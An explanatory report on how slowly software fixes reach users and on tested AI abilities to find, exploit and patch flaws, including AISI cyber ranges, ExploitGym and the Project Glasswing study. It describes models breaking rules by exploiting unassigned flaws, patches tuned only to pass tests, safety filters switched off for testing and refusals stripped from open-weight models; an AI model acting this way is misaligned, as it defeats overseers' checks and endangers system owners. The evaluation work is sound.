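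Suppose a shop's application uses a framework that depends on a vulnerable library. If the framework allows any compatible version of the library, the shop's developers can install the fixed version without waiting for a new framework release. If it requires one exact version, they have to wait for that release or override the requirement. Even when the framework allows other versions, many projects keep a file that locks every component to the version used in the last build, so rebuilding the application reinstalls the vulnerable library until someone updates that file.

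Hasan and colleagues measured how long projects took to adopt a fixed release of a component they depend on. They could date 1,677 adoptions, of which 85% came after the US National Vulnerability Database had listed the flaw. For those, the median delay from listing to adoption was 88 days. In *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, Yang-Smith and Abdellatif (2025) found a median delay of 151 days across 46,536 cases in which a fix was available to a directly dependent package.

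Both results cover only dependents that eventually updated, so the typical delay for all exposed projects is probably longer. Hasan and colleagues' data contain 44,450 pairs of a vulnerability and a project exposed to it, and the 1,677 adoptions make up under 4% of them. For the rest, nobody knows whether the project updated late, never updated or stopped using the component.

Most of the delay comes before anyone starts on the update. Hasan and colleagues traced 978 adoptions to a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) or an issue (an item in its task list). In the most common sequence, someone opened the request or issue a median of 105 days after the flaw was listed, and the project adopted the fix the same day. Only 12 of the 171 entries the researchers read mentioned the vulnerability, so most projects seem to have received the fix through routine maintenance rather than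 in response to the warning.

That also explains why early releases helped so little. When silent fixes came out before their flaws were disclosed, only 11% of adoptions happened before the disclosure.

Sometimes the delay comes before the fix is released. When high-severity flaws were disclosed before a fixed release was available, the median wait for that release was 54 to 62 days, depending on the order of events.

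Studies of other package collections often report much longer times because they start counting earlier. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) finds that JavaScript packages take about 4 years and 11 months on average to fix a vulnerability, counted from the first vulnerable version. Most of that time can pass before anyone knows about the flaw. *Chasing the Clock* (2025) cites research finding that vulnerabilities in Python packages often took more than three years to identify. AI discovery could considerably shorten the time it takes to find a flaw without making any project install its updates sooner.

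None of these package studies follows a fix through to a running server. Adding up the medians for each stage also doesn't give the median for the whole process. Suppose there are three stages in sequence, and at each stage half of the remaining cases finish every 30 days. The medians add up to 90 days, but the median for the whole process is about 116 days, because a long delay at any one stage can hold up the fix.

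The best-known example of such a chain is Log4j, an open-source component that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a critical flaw and released a fix that turned out to be incomplete, and three more releases followed within the month. Administrators who had installed the first fix right away had to update again. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

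Finding Log4j was the larger difficulty. Many products contained a copy inside another component, so administrators who had never installed Log4j could still be running it, and they often had to wait for the product's vendor to ship an update. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer. Adoption of the fix levels off because some products no longer have a vendor and some machines have been forgotten, and faster patching elsewhere does little to protect these systems.

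### Automatic updates

If most fixes arrive through routine maintenance, automating it should help. GitHub's Dependabot opens pull requests that replace old components with newer ones. Its version updates do this for every new release, while its security updates do it only after a public advisory about a vulnerability. For each project that adopted a fix, Hasan and colleagues looked for signs of which feature it was using at the time.

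| Signs of Dependabot at adoption | Adoptions | Median delay after release | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

Version updates have a clear timing advantage because they can deliver a silent fix before anyone announces the flaw. The table doesn't show that switching them on would cut a project's delay from 111 days to 10, because teams that set them up probably maintain their projects better in other ways too. A fairer test would compare the same projects before and after switching on version updates, or switch them on for a random selection of projects.

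Even with version updates, almost a third of adoptions came more than 90 days late. Dependabot can open a request within hours, but a developer normally has to accept it. In one small group of adoptions, the request was opened a median of 74 days before the flaw was disclosed, but the project didn't adopt the fix until 45 days after disclosure.

Measuring how often developers accept such requests gives too favourable a picture of how projects install fixes overall. A study of requests would miss the 42% of Maven adoptions that had no linked request or issue. Among the entries that Hasan and colleagues read, updates proposed by bots reached the project a median of 9 days after release, compared with 89 days for those proposed by developers, so a study of bot updates alone would cover mainly the fastest cases.

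Developers have a good reason to hesitate before installing an update, because a new version can change how a component behaves and break the program that uses it. A project with thorough automated tests can detect many such problems and accept most updates without a person reading them. If a project without tests accepts updates automatically, its users, rather than its developers, find the broken updates.

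Updating quickly also carries a security risk, because the new release may be malicious. In September 2025, attackers took over a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other very popular JavaScript packages. The maintainers and the registry removed them within hours, but any project that installed new releases immediately could have received one.

A project that ignores every release until it is three days old would have avoided those versions, which is the argument for a short waiting period. The wait still works if every project adopts it, as long as someone else, such as the registry or a security company, examines new releases in the meantime. It offers little protection against a patient attacker. The back door in the compression tool XZ Utils, for example, stayed in published releases for about five weeks in 2024 before an engineer noticed it.

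The risk of waiting to install a fix depends on when attacks begin. If they start five days after the fix is released, a company that waits three days and then updates every machine automatically has no exposure. With a seven-day wait, each machine is open to attack for two days. If attacks start on the day of the release, even the three-day wait leaves each machine open for three days. All of these are far below the 38.6 machine-days in the earlier example, so a project that waits briefly and then updates reliably is still exposed for much less time than one that updates with no fixed schedule.

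One compromise is to wait a few days before installing ordinary releases but install security fixes at once. This works for fixes labeled as security fixes, but 43% of the Maven fixes were silent, and an update tool would delay them like ordinary releases. As attackers get better at recognizing silent fixes from the code, that delay gives them time to exploit the flaw before the fix is installed. An attacker who controls a maintainer's account could also label a malicious release as an urgent security fix, so projects that skip the wait for security fixes need confirmation from a source other than the release itself, such as a reviewed advisory.

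### The outages of November 2026

Updates can also take down the systems they are meant to protect. In November 2026, a series of outages hit large companies and US government agencies within a week, and many people suspected AI or hurried security patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations for the outages.

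| Organization | Date | Explanation given | Attributed to security patching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 November | Failure during a server upgrade, later traced to a hidden defect in a network fix | No; Microsoft did not say what the fix was for |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | Network malfunction | No |
| United Airlines | 16 November | System outage | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug affecting internal hardware systems | No |
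| Apple | 17 November | Internal update | No |
| Marriott | 17 November | Technical issue | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | Yes, by the director of national intelligence |

Only the NSA's outage has been publicly linked to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that work on the PHP flaws had caused some systems to "not come back up". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that multiple sources gave the same cause. The outage affected an internal network for classified communication 27 days after PHP released its fixes. On 20 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network seemed to be working again.

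The link to AI in this case is indirect. Researchers used AI to build exploits for the PHP flaws, which made the repair urgent, but nobody has said that an AI system did the NSA's maintenance. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was still unknown whether AI had found the vulnerability behind the work. Clayton's reference to the previous month's PHP alert suggests that AI had at least played a part.

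The evidence that AI was involved in the other outages is even weaker. Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration said that AI had nothing to do with theirs. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, blamed AI, relying on a claim by one unnamed person in the technology industry. The government and most of the companies said they had no evidence that the disruptions were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

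At least two of the other outages, Microsoft's and Apple's, followed changes to the companies' own systems. An administrator deciding how fast to install a fix has to weigh the risk of an outage, whether or not the change concerns security. Many organizations update a few machines first and watch them before updating the rest. This limits the damage from a faulty update but leaves the other machines open to attack in the meantime.

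## What controlled tests show AI can find, exploit and repair

A delay in installing a fix does harm only if someone can attack the flaw in the meantime. Under test conditions, the strongest AI models of 2026 break into simulated company networks and turn known flaws into working exploits. They also write patches that maintainers accept, but much less is known about how often those patches are correct. A computer can check an exploit in seconds by looking for its expected effect, but no quick test can confirm that a patch blocks every way of using the flaw without breaking the program.

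### Exercises and simulated intrusions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tests their ability to attack systems partly through capture-the-flag exercises. The model has to break into a small target system with a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI grades the exercises by how much experience a person would need to complete them, with expert level meaning ten years or more. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate at expert level, where no model had completed any exercise before April 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

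Each exercise tests only one skill, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must take over all of it while reading and writing at most 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would set off alarms.

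A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of attempts that complete all 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% success rate at each step to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, so the calculation shows only how sensitive the completion rate is to reliability at each step.

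AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is clearer evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

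Results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 and finds that every tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount of progress, with no levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A published score therefore measures what a model did on a given budget, and an attacker who spends more may get further.

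To track progress, AISI estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert and calculates the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend and solved nearly all the longest exercises, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The exercises are now too short to measure the full ability of such models, because the longest takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

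AISI has since built harder ranges with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

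| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

At first, the best result was occasional success on a weakly defended network with a planted attack route. Within eight months, it was consistent success on a better protected network with no planted route. AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public versions may refuse the task or fail at it.

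### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

In other tests, the model receives a flaw and only has to exploit it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has two hours and one attempt to run code that it has no permission to run, and must retrieve a flag to prove that it succeeded. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the model exploited a flaw other than the one supplied.

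Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits, or 17% of the total, and GPT-5.5 produced 120, or 13%. For these runs, the team switched off the standard defences in operating systems and browsers that make flaws harder to exploit. It then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

| Model | Defences off | Defences on | Estimated cost per exploit, counting failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
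| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $1,303 |

The last column is the average cost of an attempt multiplied by 898, then divided by the number of successes with defences off. GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost an average of only $23, but nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed. With defences on, each success would cost several times more.

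Ordinary defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. These defences work even when nobody knows about the particular flaw, so they also protect systems before a fix exists or a company installs it. They did not stop the remaining exploits, and an attacker needs only one working exploit to break into a system.

The benchmark probably understates what the models can do. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, which would make a perfect score unattainable. Mythos Preview was also still finding new exploits when the time limit was extended to six hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes. Models also often used a better flaw than the one they had been given, which fails the benchmark's rule but would serve a real attacker just as well. Mythos Preview retrieved the flag in 226 tasks, 69 of them through another flaw, and GPT-5.5 did so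 in 210, including 90 through another flaw.

The models ran without the safety filters that their developers apply to public versions. When the team switched OpenAI's default filters back on and gave GPT-5.5 its ordinary instructions, the filters stopped every attempt, 88% of them before the model had used any tools.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 flaws in one browser engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the fix, much like an attacker studying a newly released patch. It earns partial credit for 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 21.4%.

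These scores include partial credit, so they don't show the share of flaws a model can exploit. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% without producing one complete exploit, while the strongest models produced complete exploits for about 20 of the 41 flaws. A model that scores half as high as another may therefore be of no practical use to an attacker. Newer models score higher. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports results from the Chinese company Z.ai of 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 54.4% for Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, so small differences between their figures mean little.

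Models can also do this with recent fixes for current products. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at an estimated $2,000 each. Lbath and colleagues cite a later test in which an open-weight model attacked six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out.

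Faster exploit writing does the most harm to organizations that had been patching quickly enough to stay safe. If the time an attacker needs to write an exploit falls from ten days to one, a company that installs fixes on the fifth day goes from no exposure to four days. Attackers gain little against slow projects, which are exposed for months either way.

### Systems that write patches

The largest public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, and the competing systems had to find and patch them without human help. After the final in August 2025, DARPA announced that the seven teams' systems had found 54 planted flaws across 70 challenges and patched 43. The average task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and supplied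 patches for 11 of these.

The 54 and 43 are totals for all seven teams, so no single system did that well. Planted flaws also make grading easier, because the organisers know what each one is and can prepare tests for it. The cost has probably fallen since the competition. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 report in which the security firm RunSybil reproduced top results from the competition with publicly available models and $600.

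CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, fixes flaws that developers introduced by accident. It writes a patch, tests whether the patch removes the underlying cause and whether it breaks anything else, and passes on only patches that succeed on both counts. Lbath and colleagues report that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes by October 2025. Google's researchers reviewed the patches before sending them, so the 72 fixes reflect their judgement as well as the agent's. Google hasn't published how many patches the agent's tests or the reviewers rejected, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

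Maintainers merged every Linux kernel patch submitted from PortGPT, an open-source agent, compared with 69% for Patch the Planet. PortGPT's task was easier because someone had already worked out how to remove the flaw, and the agent only had to adapt that fix to older versions of the kernel.

A maintainer's acceptance of a patch is only a rough measure of whether the patch is correct. Maintainers may reject a sound patch because it doesn't suit the project's design or because someone else has already fixed the flaw. If they are overworked, they may merge a faulty patch that looks reasonable.

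### Why a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

Suppose a program fails when someone enters a user name longer than 64 characters. An AI system adds a length check to the sign-up form. The long name that used to cause the failure now produces an error message, and the project's tests still pass. But the program also imports user names from files, which the check doesn't cover, so the flaw remains.

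A second system might try to fix the same flaw by rejecting every name that contains an accent, because the name in the failure report had one. That patch also passes if no name in the test suite has an accent, but it leaves the flaw in place and locks out some legitimate users.

In both cases the tests cover a few inputs, but the patch has to work for every input. When an AI system keeps revising its patch until the tests pass, it makes the problem worse by selecting for patches that satisfy those particular tests. Lbath and colleagues therefore count a patch as correct only if a maintainer or an independent check confirms that it removes the cause of the vulnerability without breaking the software.

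The published error rates measure different things and range from under 1% to about 20%.

| What people measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws that models fixed in a benchmark | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: 81–84%; open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash: 80% | The benchmark supplies the flaw and the setting |
| Patches that OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for partners, later withdrew | 0.53% | Counts only mistakes that someone noticed |
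| AI judge's agreement with a careful human reader about fixes for real flaws | 85% | Hides which kind of mistake the judge makes |
| Older security fixes that left part of the flaw in place | About 7% of 4,080 | Predates AI-written patches |

The Defense Factory's rate looks about 30 times better than the benchmark's failure rate of 16 to 20%. Some of the difference is real, because the service releases only patches that pass its checks. Much of the rest may come from how people discover mistakes. When a patch breaks their software, users complain quickly and companies withdraw it. An incomplete fix causes no trouble until someone attacks the part of the flaw that remains, so companies may never learn about it.

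The 7% figure for older fixes is a stricter measure than counting withdrawals, because researchers searched for incomplete fixes. A fair comparison would apply the same search to AI-written patches.

An 85% agreement rate alone also doesn't show that a judge can recognise wrong patches. If 85% of the patches in a test were correct, a judge that approved every patch would agree with a careful reader 85% of the time and catch no mistakes. Suppose instead that an AI system writes 100 patches, 80 of them correct, and a judge identifies 85% of the correct patches and 85% of the wrong ones. It approves 68 correct patches and 3 wrong ones, which cuts the share of wrong patches from 20% to about 4%. But it also rejects 12 correct patches, and a maintainer still can't tell which of the 71 approved patches are wrong.

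AI probably does worse than these averages on difficult flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the software company 1Password, which concludes that AI-written patches for complex, novel vulnerabilities are often defective. They also cite a benchmark in which a language model working on its own introduced new vulnerabilities with its fixes.

A faulty patch can leave users worse off than an open report. Once the maintainer publishes the patch, the flaw is marked as fixed and deployers stop worrying about it, but attackers can read the change to locate a flaw that was never fully repaired.

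### How much of the work people still do

Claims about what AI can do in security research are hard to compare because they rarely specify how much of the work people did. News reports can describe both a system that flags suspicious code for an expert and one that delivers a finished fix as AI that "finds and fixes" flaws. Lbath and colleagues address this by rating systems on autonomy levels, which follow the levels of driving automation and are based on what work is left for the human.

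| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Advises a person who carries out every action |
| 2 | Carries out the specific steps a person sets |
| 3 | Plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| 4 | Completes the task on a given target without any human intervention |
| 5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods |

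A system keeps its level even if a person checks its results afterwards, but Lbath and colleagues count the level only if most of those results are correct. They call the results expert when they are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has measured experts. The measure ignores flaws that a system misses, because nobody knows how many a real program contains, so an agent that reports three flaws, all real, and overlooks fifty gets the top mark.

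The scale applies separately to four tasks: finding a flaw, confirming that it is real, writing a patch and checking a patch.

| Task | Level 4, mostly correct | Level 4, as correct as an expert | Open-weight models at level 4 | Strongest evidence for closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | June 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 | Independent confirmation |
| Confirm a flaw | June 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 | Independent confirmation |
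| Write a patch | October 2025 | September 2026 | August 2026, by inference | Reports with details others can check |
| Check a patch | October 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026, on a benchmark only | Mostly the developers' own reports |

Outside security firms assessed 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings, in code that experts and automated tools had examined for years, and confirmed 90.6% of them as flaws. There is no comparable outside assessment of patch checking, which Lbath and colleagues call the least measured task. If they leave out results supported only by a developer's own report, patch checking reaches level 4 in September 2026 instead of October 2025, and publicly available systems fall back to level 3. The other dates depend less on such reports. For example, the dates for finding and confirming flaws move only from June to August 2025.

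The gap matters because reliable automatic patch checking would let maintainers accept AI-written fixes without reading each one. Until someone measures how often automatic checkers approve bad patches, a careful maintainer has to review every fix, and reports are already piling up awaiting review.

The ratings involve judgement, so the broad order of events is more reliable than any particular month. The two researchers who checked the ratings at first agreed with the level the AI agents had assigned in only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and type of access. After they made their rules more precise and had the agents start again, they agreed on 15.

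### How long a capability stays restricted

A developer that limits access to its strongest model can give defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most important alternative because their developers can't monitor use, withdraw the model or block an account once people have downloaded the files. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals, though they may not need to. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten exploit-development tasks.

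AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Other estimates fall in a similar range, except those based on documented use on real software.

| Estimate | Months behind closed models |
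|---|---|
| AISI, exercises and ranges, July 2026 | 4–7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, a research group, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Lbath and colleagues, twelve security benchmarks | About 8, with a range of 5.4–10 |
| Lbath and colleagues, first documented level 4 on real software, mostly correct | About 10 |
| The same, as correct as an expert | About 14 |

The last two figures are upper limits because they include the time needed to build a system around a new open-weight model, use it on real code and publish the result. An attacker would skip the publishing.

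Open-weight models keep catching up with the previous frontier as newer closed models move ahead, and GLM-5.3 shows how short the delay can be. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model on security tasks and held back its files for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It then became available to anyone, four months after Anthropic's partners had received Mythos Preview. When Anthropic compared the two on flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. In Z.ai's ExploitBench results, however, GLM-5.3 was still far behind Mythos 5, the newer closed model.

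The most recent comparison fits this pattern. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) finds the two models level on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's files came out in November. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held", although neither model completed the hardest range.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also made the least progress. But when both a cheap and an expensive model can do a task, an attacker can make more attempts on the same budget with the cheap one. On exercises that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek cost 28 cents.

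The value of a head start of four to eight months depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in a Java component on the first day. The maintainer takes 100 days to release a fix, which is typical for vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records, and a project that uses the component takes the median 86 days to adopt it. The project then has the fix on day 186. If the head start is four months, anyone can download a comparable model 66 days before that. If it is eight months, the project has the fix almost two months before such a model is available. If the partner finds the flaw three months into the period, the project gets the fix too late in both cases.

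Restricted release therefore helps mainly software owners who can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes within a few months. Four months is plenty for a browser that updates itself, but for a component used in hundreds of other products, it may only be long enough to write the first fix. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restriction delays the spread of these capabilities "by months only" and that defenders should assume attackers have them.

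That advice may understate the value of a delay of months. Even a temporary delay prevents attacks if defenders use it to remove flaws that an attacker would otherwise have found first. But restricting access also weakens defence by shutting out maintainers who are not among the chosen partners. Capability tests can measure how long the delay lasts, but they can't show whether its benefits outweigh the harm of excluding those maintainers.

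### Defenders, targets and motives

In most of the ranges, nobody was trying to stop the attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then threw the intruder out. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed would be about 19%, so an attacker who could otherwise finish 60% of attempts would finish about 12%. A model could do better by moving carefully, but AISI's early ranges gave it no reason to. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Zero Energy's stronger controls reduce this doubt but don't remove it, because blocking an action doesn't do everything a defender could, such as noticing the attempt, changing the passwords and looking for what else the intruder did.

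Retrying a failed attack can also be harder outside a test. A tester can restart a failed run and pay only for the tokens, but on a real network the first failure may reveal the attack and lead the owner to block that route.

The tests also use preselected targets. ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the model a known flaw in software it can run and study, and "The Last Ones" starts with the attacker already inside the network. Real attackers have to get in, often without the source code, the exact version number or any certainty that a usable flaw exists. ExploitGym includes no Windows, iOS or Android software. Its flaws come from heavily tested open-source projects, and obscure, less closely examined business software could be easier to exploit.

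Finally, the model in a test attacks because a researcher tells it to. The test measures how much an attack would cost, but not how many people want to carry one out or what they would gain. A criminal with a working method, such as stolen passwords, has little reason to pay $2,000 for a new exploit unless it reaches victims the old method doesn't. A state agency trying to get into one network might pay a hundred times as much. Only records of actual attacks can show which of these groups has started to use the models, and for what.

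## What happened when some firms got a stronger model first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was far better at finding flaws than any on public sale. Mosk used this unequal access as a natural experiment. Within six months, the large US firms with the model had published more than twice as many flaws in their products as they probably would have without it. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers did not exploit noticeably more of these firms' flaws, but this result is much less certain because it comes from few cases.

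### Who could use the model

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with twelve launch partners. They were Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other, unnamed organizations also got access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, and said it had no plans to release the model generally.

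Chinese and Russian firms could not take part in Project Glasswing. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it also barred companies with majority owners there, wherever they operate. That ban covered all of Anthropic's models and came seven months before the project, so the firms' exclusion was not based on their recent security records.

The difference in access was clearest in April and May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Newer models followed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company created its Fable models to offer similar abilities more widely, with safeguards that limit risky uses. Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 for two weeks.

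| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| March | Launch partners are already using Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing |
| 19 May | IBM announces that it has joined |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations |
| Mid-June to about 1 July | Export controls interrupt access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| August | Z.ai releases GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with similar exploit-writing ability to Mythos Preview |
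| 6 October | Glasswing members start moving to a programme with three levels of access |

### Comparing two changes

A method called difference-in-differences compares the change in one group's disclosures with the change in the other's. This helps separate the effect of Mythos Preview from the growth in disclosures across the industry in 2026, which a simple count of flaws before and after April would include. It also accounts for existing differences between firms, such as Microsoft publishing far more flaws than Huawei even before the launch.

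Mosk compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. He counts each flaw under the firm whose product it affects, regardless of who found it.

| Flaws published per month | Before access | After access | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Glasswing firm | 29 | 116 | 4.0 times |
| All Chinese firms together | 157 | 193 | 1.2 times |

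If the Glasswing firms' flaw counts had grown only as fast as the Chinese firms', they would have reached about 36 per firm. They reached 116, or 3.2 times as many. Based on these totals, that difference would be the estimated effect of the model.

Microsoft and Google alone account for about 70% of the increase in disclosures between the period before the launch and the summer, so Mosk's main estimate uses the logarithm of each firm's count. This gives a doubling at NVIDIA about as much influence as a doubling at Microsoft. By that measure, disclosures rose 2.2 times relative to the Chinese firms, or about 470 additional flaws a month across the 13 firms.

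Both calculations assume parallel trends, meaning that without Mythos Preview the two groups would have grown by the same proportion. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows what Microsoft would have published without the model. Mosk finds no significant difference in how the two groups moved in the months before access. Mosk also repeats the analysis as if the launch had happened in April 2025, and correctly finds no effect.

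### More disclosures, including serious ones

High-impact flaws increased more than any other type, so the additional flaws were not mostly minor. Mosk calls a flaw high-impact if the part of its severity score that rates possible damage is above the median.

| Type of flaw | Growth relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All | 2.2 times |
| High-impact | 2.5 times |
| Usable over a network without an account or the victim's help | 2.1 times |
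| Memory-safety flaws, where a program misuses its memory | 1.9 times |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks | 2.1 times |
| Present in many versions of a product | 1.8 times |

Memory-safety flaws are the easiest for AI systems to find because they often crash the program, which confirms the flaw. Flaws that require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do increased at least as much, which suggests the model was useful for more than finding memory-safety flaws.

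The dates on the CVE records are good evidence that firms did not inflate their numbers by publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change. However, a firm may reserve an identifier only when its fix is ready, so 22 days is not necessarily the time from discovery to disclosure.

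Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, which is the strongest sign that the model itself mattered. These internal finds account for about a third of the rise in disclosures.

But outsiders' reports to the Glasswing firms also tripled, from 18 to 54 per firm each month. Some came from organizations that may have had Mythos Preview, such as other partners. Reports from unaffiliated individuals, who did not have it, tripled too, so something else must have contributed. People may have been using public AI models to search popular American products for vulnerabilities.

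Another of Mosk's checks suggests that Mythos Preview wasn't the only cause. Chinese firms also couldn't use Anthropic's public models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February onwards, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from 2.2 times to 1.6 times. That may be too low, because the February effect also includes some of what the launch partners did with Mythos Preview in March.

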